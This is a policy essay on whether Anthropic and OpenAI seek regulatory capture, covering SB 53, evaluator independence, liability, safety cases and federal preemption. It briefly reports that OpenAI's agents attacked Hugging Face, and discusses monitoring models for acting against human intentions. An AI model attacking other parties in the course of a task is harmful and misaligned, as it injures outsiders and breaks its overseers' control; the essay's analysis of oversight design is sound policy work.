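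The suspicion was already common in Silicon Valley. In June 2023 the investor Marc Andreessen published an essay with a section called "The Baptists and Bootleggers of AI", after Yandle's model (Andreessen, 2023). The essay is still the best-known use of the model in this debate. According to Fortune (2023), he wanted companies to build AI as fast as they liked but opposed regulatory capture, by which he meant wealthy companies designing rules that only they could meet. Altman had recently said he opposed regulatory capture too, while recommending licences for the most capable models.

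Sacks returned to the subject in September 2026, after Amodei called for pacing and Altman agreed. In a post reproduced by Townhall (2026), he told them to go ahead. He argued that Anthropic and OpenAI had a duopoly at the frontier, so they could slow down without anyone's permission. He said they did not need an antitrust exemption "so you can form a cartel", an approval process that replaced product liability, or evaluators to police competitors who were not at the frontier. He added that slowing down would be good business, because a damaging cyberattack could expose the companies to enormous claims and customers prefer predictable models.

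Another critic, Erick Erickson, argues in a column for Townhall that a large company can easily absorb the fixed cost of an audit but a start-up cannot, while liability grows with what a product does. A large company that asks for audits and says nothing about liability has therefore chosen the burden that suits it.

The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* describes how AI companies could profit without keeping rivals out. The leading companies spend heavily because each fears that another will overtake it, and an agreed slowdown would let them all spend less. Suppose two companies each spend $20 billion a year on research, mostly to keep up with each other. If both cut this to $15 billion, each saves $5 billion and neither falls behind. Without an agreement, neither dares to cut. The article also compares outside evaluators to the published freight rates that American railway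 cartels once lobbied for. Those rates exposed members who secretly undercut the others, and evaluators could expose a company that exceeded the agreed pace.

This is a serious argument, and it explains why companies that lose money might welcome a slowdown better than the start-up version does. However, a sincere safety agreement would save the same money and need the same evaluators, so neither the savings nor the evaluators are evidence of which kind of agreement Amodei wants.

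### Do the facts support it?

Sacks's claim about start-ups does not fit the law that prompted it. The California State Assembly's analysis describes SB 53 as a "very light-touch" bill for developers of the most powerful and expensive models, and most start-ups don't train models that large. However, Lawfare notes that start-ups dispute how well such thresholds protect them. Thresholds can also be lowered later.

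Anthropic was not "principally responsible" for state regulation either. According to the Assembly's analysis, SB 53 followed the recommendations of a working group that Governor Newsom convened after he vetoed SB 1047. Campus Technology's *Anthropic Announces Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024) reported that Anthropic gave SB 1047 only qualified approval, after revisions it had helped to influence. Anthropic took no position on the stricter version of New York's RAISE Act. But it was the only major AI company to publicly back SB 53, according to Bloomberg, as cited in The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*.

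The duopoly that Sacks described may have been short-lived, given Google's releases that autumn. His claim also gives only mixed support to the charge of regulatory capture, because two companies with a widening lead hardly need a law to stay ahead, but they would gain the most from stopping a newcomer that did threaten them.

Erickson complained that Amodei's September essay did not mention liability. In November, Amodei proposed that companies stay liable for harm caused by their carelessness even if they have obeyed every rule. This proposal meets both Erickson's and Sacks's objections, provided that Anthropic supports a bill that includes it.

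Another claim rests on hearsay. In August 2026 the investor Gavin Baker said on a podcast that people he trusted had heard Amodei predict that Anthropic might one day be the only private company in the world. Anthropic's communications chief called this "complete and utter nonsense" (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*). Even if Amodei said it, the prediction would not be evidence that Anthropic planned to gain such power through regulation.

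### The replies

Clark called Sacks's attack "perplexing". He said Anthropic agreed with the administration on many things and had backed a state law only because Congress was slow. He argued that simple rules, with thresholds to protect start-ups, would help the whole industry and make a harsh reaction like the one that hit nuclear power less likely. LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman also defended Anthropic (Nolan, 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*).

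A week after Sacks's post, Amodei wrote in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (2025) that Anthropic had supported the $500 million exemption in SB 53 and had proposed an early version of it. He added that tens of thousands of start-ups are Anthropic's customers, so harming them would make no sense. The exemption is a good answer to Sacks, but the point about customers is weaker, because a company that wants more customers can also want fewer competitors.

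Amodei went further in his reply to Baker in August 2026, writing that Anthropic tries to design proposals that slow down frontier companies and help smaller competitors. He gave the revenue thresholds as one example and said Anthropic had objected to the lower threshold in SB 1047. He also said the best models should face stricter tests than less capable ones, and that pacing should not constrain companies that are catching up. Whether pacing would help those companies depends on which models trigger the wait.

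The accusers have interests of their own. Sacks and Baker are investors, and Andreessen's firm owns stakes in start-ups and helped launch a political fund that favours light regulation. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) questions the sincerity of capture accusations that seem to serve the accuser, and includes Andreessen's among its examples. But dismissing an argument because of a financial interest would also mean dismissing Anthropic's warnings about AI, since Anthropic has a financial interest too.

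### Are the evaluators independent?

Sacks called METR, the non-profit that Dario Amodei suggested as an outside evaluator, "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff". METR says it takes no money from AI companies, but The American Conservative reports that it gets part of its funding from the foundation Open Philanthropy. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei, Dario's sister.

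Karnofsky's job and marriage are public knowledge. The funding claim is harder to weigh because the article gives no amounts or dates, and a small grant from years ago would matter much less than a large share of METR's current budget.

Erickson adds that Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, who both invested in Anthropic, have given heavily to AI safety groups. His column should be read with caution because he says Anthropic's model, Claude, wrote it with only a few edits from him. It says Moskovitz led Anthropic's first large funding round, but Anthropic's 2021 announcement named Tallinn as the lead investor and Moskovitz as one of several participants. The column also dates Sacks's post to a Friday, but Sacks published it on a Sunday.

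These ties are close enough to justify a rule on conflicts of interest, but they don't show which way METR would be biased. A donor who holds Anthropic shares might want METR to go easy on the company, while one who fears AI might want it to be strict with every company, including Anthropic. To show bias, a critic would have to compare how METR treated Anthropic and its rivals when their models posed similar risks, and none of these critics has done so.

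A more ordinary conflict of interest arises when a company pays its own evaluator. The American Conservative reports that Anthropic hired the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it for $1 billion over five years. A firm that earns $200 million a year from one client has a reason to keep that client happy, whatever its staff believe about AI.

Conrad Stosz, a former head of the US government's AI testing centre, made a related criticism in *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety*, an Associated Press report carried by the Los Angeles Times. He said the companies were choosing their own evaluators and setting their own terms instead of asking for more government oversight. He also wondered whether evaluators who work inside a company could stay independent. Stosz now works for Transluce, another evaluation laboratory, so he has a professional stake in the answer.

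His description fits the voluntary arrangements that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in September. It doesn't fit Anthropic's June framework, which proposed a system for assigning evaluators to companies and letting a government agency block a release. The difference matters because an evaluator has reasons to be lenient when the company picks it, pays it and controls its access. A law could remove most of these reasons by having someone else assign and pay evaluators, and by making evaluators disclose their funders and family ties.

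### The opposite accusation

Many critics of the AI industry think companies capture policy mostly by weakening it. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 and now runs a safety advocacy group, told the Associated Press that the companies' talk of caution was a way to "dissipate and redirect" the political will to act. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's work on geopolitics, said that talk of future catastrophes distracts from present dangers such as the military use of AI.

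Wei and colleagues asked people who work on AI policy about this view. In January and February 2024, they held 17 interviews, including one group interview, with congressional staff, academics, and experts at think tanks and foundations in the United States and Europe. They did not invite anyone who worked for a developer of general-purpose AI.

Most of the interviewees worried that industry influence would lead to weak rules or none. Only three discussed using policy to affect competition, and two doubted that it was happening. One said that AI companies had not yet turned their products into a business worth protecting. The other said that regulatory barriers hardly mattered when a training run cost a billion dollars. A former congressional staff member suggested that large companies might want the law to require what they already do, so that they would spend nothing more while their competitors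 had to catch up.

The interviewees also described how companies exert influence. Agenda-setting, which means steering what policymakers discuss and how they think about it, came up in 15 of the 17 interviews. Direct advocacy, such as private meetings, came up in 13, and influence over academic research came up in 10. Even so, most interviewees did not think companies had already captured American AI policy.

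The interviews used a small, non-random sample and took place before the fight over SB 1047. The claim that AI companies had no business to protect is also out of date. Kahn cites a report that Anthropic's annualized revenue had reached $65 billion by August 2026. At that size, the company has much more to gain from a barrier to entry than it did in early 2024.

In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026), Birhane, Angius and colleagues listed 27 mechanisms of capture, including lobbying, political donations, disregard for existing laws and exaggerated claims about technology. They found 249 instances of these in 100 news articles. Twenty-five of the articles came from a collection that researchers had shared in a private forum. The other 75 were Reuters reports published between October 2023 and March 2025, around three international AI summits and the final negotiations on the EU's AI Act.

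The most common justification, that regulation stifles innovation, appeared in 16 of the 100 articles. Complaints about red tape appeared in 15 and appeals to competitiveness in 12. This fits the view that companies mainly argue for less regulation.

The counts depend heavily on which articles the researchers chose and how they read them. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the articles from the forum but in only 3% of the Reuters reports. Two people read each article. At first they recorded exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 of the 100 articles and had none in common for 35, and they settled the differences by discussion. None of the 27 mechanisms specifically describes a company seeking strict rules to burden its rivals, so the study was unlikely to find much of that even if it was common. Birhane and colleagues say they did not try to measure how much capture occurs or what causes it. Their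 study is a useful catalogue of methods, but it does not prove that the 249 instances were cases of capture.

### Advantages that need no capture

Faster approval of established companies' models than of newcomers' would not prove that a licensing agency had been captured, because an unbiased regulator can produce the same pattern. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter showed this in *Protection without Capture* (2004). The regulator in his analysis learns about products over time and worries about approving a dangerous one. It needs less new evidence about a firm it already knows, so older firms get an advantage that nobody intended.

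Suppose an agency approves a model once it is 95% sure the model is safe. Safe models always pass its test and unsafe ones pass half the time, so each pass doubles the odds that a model is safe. From experience, the agency starts 80% sure about the established company's model, but only 50% sure about the newcomer's. The established company then needs three passes and the newcomer needs five. If each test takes 20 days, the newcomer waits 100 days instead of 60, although its model may be just as safe.

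Evidence over time can distinguish this kind of learning from capture. An agency that learns should review the newcomer faster as the newcomer builds a record, and should have become more wary of OpenAI after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. If established companies kept their advantage whatever they did, capture would be the better explanation.

Companies may also want a rule because it makes their promises to one another believable. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, modelled a developer that builds a general-purpose model and a specialist that adapts it for a particular use. Both can invest in making the product safer, which brings in revenue that they share.

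In one of their examples, the developer and the specialist split the revenue equally. Without regulation, the developer brings safety up to 0.25, the specialist raises it to 0.5, and each earns about 0.19. If the law requires 0.5 from the developer and a final level of 1, safety doubles and each company's earnings rise to 0.25.

They could not get this result through an informal agreement. Once the developer had invested its 0.5, the specialist would earn more by stopping at 0.75, and the developer would end up with about 0.13, less than it started with. The developer can foresee this, so it won't make the investment unless something binds the specialist. Laufer and colleagues suggest that this may be why some companies openly ask for regulation.

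The companies in this model are business partners, and the model has no newcomers, so it can't show that Anthropic and OpenAI would both gain from a safety law. But rivals may have a similar problem, in that each may be willing to spend more on safety, or to slow down, only if the other has to do the same. This is also the best answer to Sacks's advice to go ahead alone.

In the same model, a developer can profit from a weak rule. If the law requires a final safety level of 0.49 and puts the whole duty on the specialist, the developer stops investing in safety. Its profit rises to about 0.25, the specialist's falls almost to zero, and the product is slightly less safe than with no rule at all. One of the European experts in Wei and colleagues' study feared a law like this, which would impose duties on companies that use general-purpose models but not on those that build them. OpenAI's 2022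 white paper on GPT-3 leaned toward this approach. OpenAI may well have believed its argument, but it also stood to gain from such a law.

### Four tests

Since the outcome of a rule cannot settle why a company supported it, the company's own choices are better evidence. Four questions are useful:

1. Does the company support rules that cost it more than they cost its rivals?
2. Does it accept liability for the harm its products cause?
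3. Does it back exemptions for smaller firms, including firms that could become serious rivals?
4. Does it ask for the same things in private as in public?

A company can pass some of these tests for selfish reasons. When KQED asked Amodei about SB 53, he said that Anthropic did not want to stifle competition "or even just be accused of stifling competition". Proposing an exemption for start-ups also protects a company's own reputation. Passing the tests is therefore better evidence that a company is not planning to exclude rivals than that its intentions are good.

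### Anthropic

Anthropic gave up little by supporting SB 53, because it already did most of what the law requires. The former congressional staff member in Wei and colleagues' study would have predicted this. Anthropic's 14-day wait before using a leading new model in its own research is a burden no rival has to bear, but so far a small one. Anthropic also wants to keep advanced American chips out of China, which would hold back Chinese competitors, but Amodei says it gave up significant revenue by refusing to sell to companies under Chinese control. Overall, Anthropic has accepted some burdens that its rivals escape, but none yet that would seriously weaken it.

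It does better on liability. In 2024 it asked California to penalise developers only once harm had occurred or was imminent, so the main incentive to be careful would have been the threat of paying for harm. Its position in November 2026 would add compulsory precautions and keep liability. A victim would still have to prove carelessness, which may be difficult when only the developer understands the model.

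Anthropic's record on exemptions has become more mixed. Exempting newcomers defeats the purpose of a rule meant to exclude them, so Anthropic's early proposal for the exemption in SB 53 is real evidence against the charge. The spending test in its June 2026 framework fits more easily with a wish to burden rivals, because it would cover the most likely challengers, but there is also a good safety reason for the test.

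Anthropic does worst on private lobbying. The draft bill it showed members of Congress in October would have given the government much less power to stop a model than Amodei had publicly called for. Distrust of the Trump administration may explain part of the gap. If the motive was selfish, Anthropic wanted to limit the government's power over its own models, which is corrosive capture rather than a barrier to entry. Anthropic has published no internal documents like those Philip Morris had to release, so outsiders cannot compare what its executives told one another with what they told Congress.

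### OpenAI

OpenAI's record fits the start-up version of the charge even less well. OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a bill that a company seeking heavy rules to exclude rivals could have supported. In 2025 it asked California to accept compliance with other arrangements in place of the state's own rules, a change that would have reduced its compliance work.

A California bill on companion chatbots, SB 1119, is a possible exception. Kahn reports that OpenAI endorsed it in September 2026, weeks after launching a version of ChatGPT for teenagers. The bill would probably cost OpenAI more than a rival that sells mainly to businesses. But the independent audits it requires would be a heavier burden for a small chatbot company than for OpenAI. The endorsement is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how much each company would pay.

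Evidence on liability is missing because OpenAI's calls for national rules have concentrated on testing, outside assessment and incident reports, without specifying who should pay after an accident. A clear statement from OpenAI that compliance would not protect it from lawsuits would be informative. The company has been fairly consistent on exemptions, asking governments in both 2023 and 2026 to spare smaller developers.

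OpenAI's less public conduct raises more doubts. It sent EU officials a white paper objecting to the high-risk category but did not publish those objections at the time, and within a year Altman was asking Congress to require licences. OpenAI said it could "live with" SB 53, but only after the bill had passed. The Decoder mentions reports that OpenAI tried to pressure the bill's supporters with legal threats. OpenAI has said that its subpoenas to advocacy groups concerned its lawsuit with Elon Musk, so the reports do not show whether it wanted to weaken the bill. OpenAI's president has also used his own money to help fund a campaign against the sponsor of the RAISE Act.

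The EU case probably comes closest to capture in Carpenter and Moss's sense. OpenAI sought a lighter rule, and the European Parliament's text moved that way. But Google and Microsoft were lobbying for much the same thing, and lawmakers may have decided for themselves that it made little sense to treat a general-purpose model as high-risk whatever people used it for. A critic would still have to show that OpenAI caused an appreciable part of the change and that the change made the public worse off.

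### Selfish motives and good rules

Proof that a company wants to exclude rivals would not show that the safety rule it supports is bad. The Chicago meatpackers wanted their smaller competitors to bear the cost of inspection, but diseased meat was still dangerous. A sincere company can also propose a rule that wastes money or protects nobody.

Kahn gives the example of food safety rules for restaurants. These rules probably favour large chains, which can spread the cost of compliance over many branches and have more political influence. Yet San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants, and few people would want to abolish the rules. The example fits frontier AI less well, because only a handful of companies compete and the loss of one could matter much more to customers. But it does show that lawmakers have to weigh any loss of competition against the harm a rule prevents, and they can do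 this without knowing why a company supports the rule.

A company's motives matter more when lawmakers have to rely on its word. Sacks conceded in his September post that he could not see what Amodei and Altman saw in their laboratories. Most members of Congress can't either, so they depend on developers to tell them how dangerous an unreleased model is and which precautions are feasible. A developer has reason to exaggerate the danger if it wants rules that keep rivals out, and to play it down if it wants to avoid regulation. Lawmakers could rely less on developers' claims if they had reports from evaluators whom the companies neither chose nor paid.

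## Would frontier AI companies tighten safety case requirements or freeze them?

The leading AI companies have good reason to support safety case requirements up to the level of their own internal practice, and much less reason to support stricter ones. Even so, Anthropic has asked for a law that would, on at least one point, demand more than the company does voluntarily.

The legal minimum is low. SB 53 and the similar laws in New York and Illinois make large developers disclose how they handle risks, but don't make them prove that a model is safe. Europe's code of practice seems to come closer to requiring that. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, designed to meet the baseline requirements of SB 53 and the code, commits the company to writing down why it considers a model's remaining risks acceptable and what foreseeable conditions would invalidate those reasons. This is the core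 of a safety case, but OpenAI itself decides whether the reasons are good enough.

### What OpenAI proposed in September 2026

OpenAI went further in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, a set of guidelines it released on 28 September. The guidelines cover reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. OpenAI said that structured safety documentation "should be required" before any such training of a frontier model continues, and that ideally the documentation would amount to a safety case.

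Despite the word "required", OpenAI presented the guidelines as best practices drawn from its own experience, not as a call for a law, and called safety cases an "aspirational north star". The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that the guidelines don't cover the company's internal use or release of a model. OpenAI addressed those stages in November in *Managing frontier AI risk*, which also describes the company's own practice.

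*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, by the Chinese financial journalist 卜, explains how the September process is meant to work. Once a safety case is complete, another employee looks for holes in it and writes a dissenting report, and the training team has to respond. Senior leaders, including the chief scientist, then review the case, and any of them can stop the training. Internal oversight bodies can read the file, and auditors get enough access to check it. People who have spent months on a model may not want to find reasons to stop, so the dissenting report is a sensible precaution, but the leaders who can stop the training all work for OpenAI.

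Lehane came closer to asking for a legal duty in his essay earlier that month. He wrote that developers "should be required" to watch for models acting against human intentions and to show that their safeguards work. He described OpenAI's reporting and monitoring framework as a company-led effort that might later inform federal policy.

### Signs that companies would hold the law where it is

A law that lets developers write their own safety frameworks mostly makes existing practice mandatory. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twelve such policies and dates the first to September 2023, two years before California passed SB 53. OpenAI says it will update its legal framework as its processes and the law change, and those updates could weaken or strengthen it.

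OpenAI also keeps a separate, more demanding internal policy, its *Preparedness Framework*. When OpenAI (2026) announced the legal document in May, it said that the internal policy included practices that went beyond current law. The framework requires adequate safeguards before the company releases a model with "High" capabilities. For a model with "Critical" capabilities, it requires them during development, even if the company plans no release. The blogger thezvi reports that Anthropic likewise wrote a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 alongside its own Responsible Scaling Policy. To thezvi, this shows that Anthropic will submit one document to satisfy the law and use a different one "for real".

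Companies may have an innocent reason for keeping two documents. If a state can fine a company for breaking the promises in its legal framework, the company's lawyers will advise it to promise little there and put its more ambitious goals in the second document. Still, the second document shows that the law requires less than these companies say they already do, so lawmakers could raise the minimum somewhat without costing OpenAI or Anthropic much.

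Internal policies are also easier to weaken than laws. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. If the old pledge had been law, Anthropic could not have dropped it, so a company that values this freedom has reason to keep the law general. But a company that fears pausing alone may be willing to pause if its rivals must do so too. The change is therefore weak evidence of what Anthropic wants from a law.

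Anthropic's October draft bill is better evidence for a freeze. Business Today reports that the bill's threshold for stopping a model, $1 billion in damage or 50 casualties, mirrors the language of California laws, including SB 53. SB 53 uses such figures to help define the risks a company has to manage and describe, and it doesn't let the state stop a release. Anthropic's bill would have used similar figures to limit when the government could intervene.

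The draft also put the burden of proof on the government, while a safety case puts it on the developer. Suppose the evidence leaves a 30% chance that a model is dangerous. A developer that had to show its model was at least 95% likely to be safe would fail, and the model would stay off the market. If the government instead had to convince a judge that the model was probably dangerous, it would fail, and customers could keep using the model.

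### Signs that they would raise it

In June Anthropic moved from asking for disclosure to asking for binding tests, and Amodei's November principles would also tie safety standards to what a model can do. Under such a rule, more capable models would have to meet higher standards without a new act of Congress.

Amodei's proposed waiting period is the clearest sign that Anthropic might accept a law stricter than its own practice. He suggested 60 to 90 days, while Anthropic's trial lasts 14 days. A company that wanted the law to match its current practice would have proposed 14. However, proposing a longer wait in an essay is easy, and supporting a bill that contained one would be stronger evidence.

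Both companies have also accepted delays. In August OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it planned to release, and kept its largest planned training run on hold. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports "significant costs and delays" to frontier research from the stricter security requirements, and that OpenAI's monitoring system adds an estimated 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it monitors. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), the company was rewriting its safety rules at the same time.

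Anthropic postponed the first stage of training its next model from November until January 2027. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that the company had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, was moving more than 100 others, and would wait longer if its safeguards were not ready in January.

OpenAI paused after its own agents had attacked another company, so it might have done so whatever it thought about regulation. According to InfoCom, Anthropic said its delay was unrelated to any security incident. The pauses show that both companies will sometimes accept delays for safety, but a company that has just paid for better safeguards may want the law to require the same of everyone and then get no stricter. OpenAI complained that it had to make such choices without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards, and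 it wants common standards so that careful companies don't fall behind. That argument is a reason to bring rivals up to OpenAI's level, but not to raise requirements beyond it.

### Federal floors and ceilings

Federal law can set a floor, which lets states adopt stricter rules, or a ceiling, which prevents this. Suppose Congress gives developers 15 days to report a serious incident and a state passes a law requiring a report within 72 hours. Developers in that state must meet the 72-hour deadline if the federal rule is a floor. If it is a ceiling, they have 15 days in every state, and only Congress can shorten the deadline.

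A federal ceiling would be stricter than any of the three state laws it displaced if it required safety cases and gave an agency the power to reject them. But the states could no longer respond when Congress fell behind. If Congress had imposed a ceiling based on SB 53 at the end of 2025, Massachusetts could not have considered adding the independent audits that Lehane says OpenAI supports there.

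Anthropic's position on preemption has shifted. In June 2025 Amodei opposed a ten-year ban on state AI laws. In June 2026, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, Anthropic wrote that "absent a strong federal law", states should keep full authority to legislate. The October draft would have displaced state rules on public risk disclosures, outside audits and incident reports. This would be consistent with the June 2026 statement if the draft was strong enough to replace those rules, but its narrow power to stop models makes that doubtful. In November Amodei said that federal law should primarily be a floor.

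Criticism may have contributed to the last change. *Anthropic’s leaked AI bill sparks backlash* (Gold, 2026) reported that Anthropic was on the defensive. The midterm elections also took place between the draft and the essay. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reported that Democrats, who have mostly resisted preemption, will control both houses of Congress from January 2027. Anthropic therefore had a political reason to prefer a floor, whatever Amodei believed.

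OpenAI's position is less settled. Brennan, Kak and Myers West (2025) recorded in *The Storm Clouds Looming Past the State Moratorium* that OpenAI had proposed making any federal requirements on AI companies voluntary. By September 2026, Lehane wanted mandatory ones. He described a strategy of "reverse federalism", in which states adopt similar laws and Congress later turns them into a national baseline. He added that "harmonization does not mean freezing requirements in place", but he supported state action "until Congress acts" and did not say whether states could go further afterwards.

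Google and Nvidia have lobbied for federal preemption of state laws. xAI has sued California and Meta has spent money on politics, but neither action shows what federal law the company would accept.

Brennan and colleagues warned that a weak federal standard could be as harmful as none if it stopped states from going further. They gave the example of facial recognition in 2019, when calls grew to ban it in areas such as policing and several technology companies stopped resisting regulation and said they supported it. Washington state eventually passed a law with Microsoft's support. According to Brennan and colleagues, it made audits optional and left out the ban on police use that many campaigners wanted. The example shows how a company can support regulation and still prevent a stricter rule, though it doesn't prove that AI companies are doing this.

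A ceiling could also be temporary. Hyperdimensional's *Be It Enacted* proposed federal disclosure rules and a three-year ban on certain new state AI laws. A temporary ban would give companies some certainty without fixing the rules permanently. But three years is a long time in this field. Amodei went from asking for disclosure to asking for the power to block models in only one year.

Congress has several proposals before it. Besides the FRONTIER Act, The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* mentions a Senate draft on catastrophic AI risks by John Thune, the Republican majority leader, with Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz. Stanton thinks Democrats could push a bill through the new Congress, though the White House may not welcome it. A company that expects the new Congress to be stricter has reason to push before January for a limit on how strict the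 rules can be, and afterwards for minimum requirements it can accept.

### What three kinds of developer should want

Earlier examples showed that an incumbent may want stricter rules when they hurt its rivals more than itself, or when it has much to lose from a rival's accident. A leading closed laboratory may fit both conditions. Suppose meeting the law costs $40 million a year and a rival does only what the law requires, while the leader already spends $100 million because its internal policy is stricter. Suppose also that the leader gains $1 million for every extra $4 million the rival must spend on compliance, because the rival has less left for research.

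| Cost of meeting the law | Leader's extra cost | Rival's extra cost | Leader's net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| $40 million | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $100 million | 0 | $60 million | $15 million |
| $150 million | $50 million | $110 million | −$22.5 million |

On these invented figures, the leader should support raising the standard to $100 million and oppose raising it to $150 million. It should be willing to support a law roughly as strict as its internal policy. If it weakens that policy, it also becomes less willing to support a stricter law.

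Fear of an accident could change this result. The leader would be $37.5 million worse off under the strictest standard than under the middle one. But if a disaster at any laboratory would cost the leader $5 billion, it should still prefer the strictest standard as long as that lowered the chance of a disaster by more than 0.75 percentage points. The potential loss may be much larger, since Anthropic went public at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion, according to Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026). However, the table leaves out the most expensive possibility, that a regulator rejects one of the leader's own models. A rejection could cost billions in lost sales, so the leader may be much more willing to accept extra work than a real chance of rejection.

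A second-tier laboratory, with fewer safety staff, should generally prefer a freeze or an exemption. It could still support a standard that rises with capability, because the leaders would face each new requirement first. If the regulator published the safety arguments it had accepted, a laboratory six months behind the leaders would have six months to adapt them. If they were secret, it would have to start from nothing and might also have to wait for an evaluator. Its position should therefore depend heavily on how much the regulator publishes. It also has less to lose than the leaders if an accident leads to a government crackdown on the whole industry, so fear of an accident should influence it less.

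Open-weight developers have the strongest reason to keep the present kind of safety case. Feakins and colleagues found that these cases mostly rely on tests that reveal no dangerous capability at release. If a model cannot help with an attack, it cannot do so on anyone's computer, at least until someone retrains it. As models improve, fewer will pass such tests, and developers will have to argue instead that their safeguards keep a dangerous model under control. A closed laboratory can point to its filters and monitoring, but an open-weight developer has neither once users run their own copies.

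The open-weight developer should therefore resist a requirement that every safety case include monitoring after release. It might accept tougher tests before publication, especially if weaker models were exempt. Lehane wrote that frontier safety rules should not become "open-weights policy by another name". Yet OpenAI's proposal of 30 November would make the ability to monitor models the main criterion at its first capability threshold. If monitoring meant watching how customers use a model, the proposal would put open-weight developers at the disadvantage Lehane said he wanted to avoid.

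### More paperwork, but no more proof

Companies could also end up writing much more about safety without having to prove more. A developer could meet every deadline for the reports and certificates required by Anthropic's June framework even if nobody ever rejected a safety argument.

The amount of evidence a developer submits matters less than what happens when the evidence is weak. Suppose developers submit 100 models, five of them dangerous, and assessors catch one of the five. Requiring twice as many documents does not improve safety if assessors still catch only one.

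Parliaments and agencies can easily check whether a company has filed a report, but most lack the expertise to judge the report's argument. thezvi notes that the major laboratories already test their models before release, so a law requiring tests would change little unless failing them had consequences. thezvi also doubts that anyone could write a rule for risk reports that Meta, xAI or the other laboratories could not evade if they wanted to.

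Under its legal framework, OpenAI decides in advance which results on some tests suggest that a model may have reached a dangerous level. But its final decision is a "holistic judgment" based on all the evidence. This may be the right way to assess a new technology, since any single test can mislead. However, it means that outsiders can't tell beforehand which results would lead OpenAI to reject a model.

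This outcome may suit an incumbent, because reports don't put its own releases at risk. The reports might still lead the public to think the models had been shown to be safe.

### How the capture charge can help or hurt

Critics who suspect every proposal of regulatory capture may block a useful increase in the standard. Hot Air objected that the outside institutions Amodei's November principles depend on are tied to Anthropic, its investors and its founders' associates. If lawmakers responded by dropping outside assessment, each developer would judge its own safety case, which would give Anthropic more freedom than it asked for.

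The charge is more useful when it identifies a requirement that suits one company. For example, OpenAI's proposed thresholds rely partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. InfoCom reports that OpenAI's published perplexity figures come from its internal code, so outsiders can't verify them. Lawmakers could ask whether an equally safe rival that used different methods would pass. In OpenAI's favour, it also proposed that common standards allow for different technical approaches.

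Critics should look for requirements that only a company's own methods can satisfy if they suspect it of wanting to shut out rivals, or for limits on what assessors may reject if they suspect it of wanting weak rules.

### Design features that prevent a freeze

Independent assessors matter most if they can reject a weak argument. Under Anthropic's October draft, evaluators would have registered with the Department of Commerce and alerted it within 72 hours if they found an "imminent enumerated risk". But an assessor may find a safety argument weak without being able to show that disaster is imminent. A stronger law would let assessors reject an argument for insufficient evidence, and would require the developer to wait until it had better evidence.

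The draft allowed companies to pay evaluators, provided the payment did not depend on the result. A company could still choose a lenient evaluator next time, which the June framework's system for assigning evaluators was meant to prevent. The law should also specify what evaluators may see. According to thezvi, companies that promised evaluators employee-level access have not fully provided it, partly because they want to protect their intellectual property.

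A regulator could also check the assessors by occasionally giving them a safety case with deliberate errors. If they accepted it, the regulator would know the standard of proof was slipping, even if every company had filed its reports.

Anthropic's proposed yearly review of which developers the law covers should also consider how much evidence a safety case needs. Lawmakers have to decide what happens if the regulator misses a review. Letting the old standard continue would favour anyone who wants a freeze, but letting it expire might leave developers with no valid way to release a model until the agency acts. It would be safer for a stricter interim standard, written in advance, to take effect automatically.

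Lawmakers could reduce the gap between developers' legal and internal policies by making them disclose it. A company would have to list every internal safety rule that was stricter than its legal framework, and report when it weakened one. If all these internal rules were enforceable, companies would probably write less ambitious ones. With disclosure alone, the regulator would learn what the leading companies already consider feasible, and could decide whether to require it from all developers.

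Finally, the regulator should publish its reasons for accepting a safety case. Newcomers could then see what had satisfied it, and critics could compare decisions over time to see whether it was accepting weaker evidence or treating an established company more gently. The regulator would have to withhold some details, such as test results that might help someone build a biological weapon, but it could still say which kinds of evidence it relied on, which objections the assessors raised, and what would make it withdraw approval.
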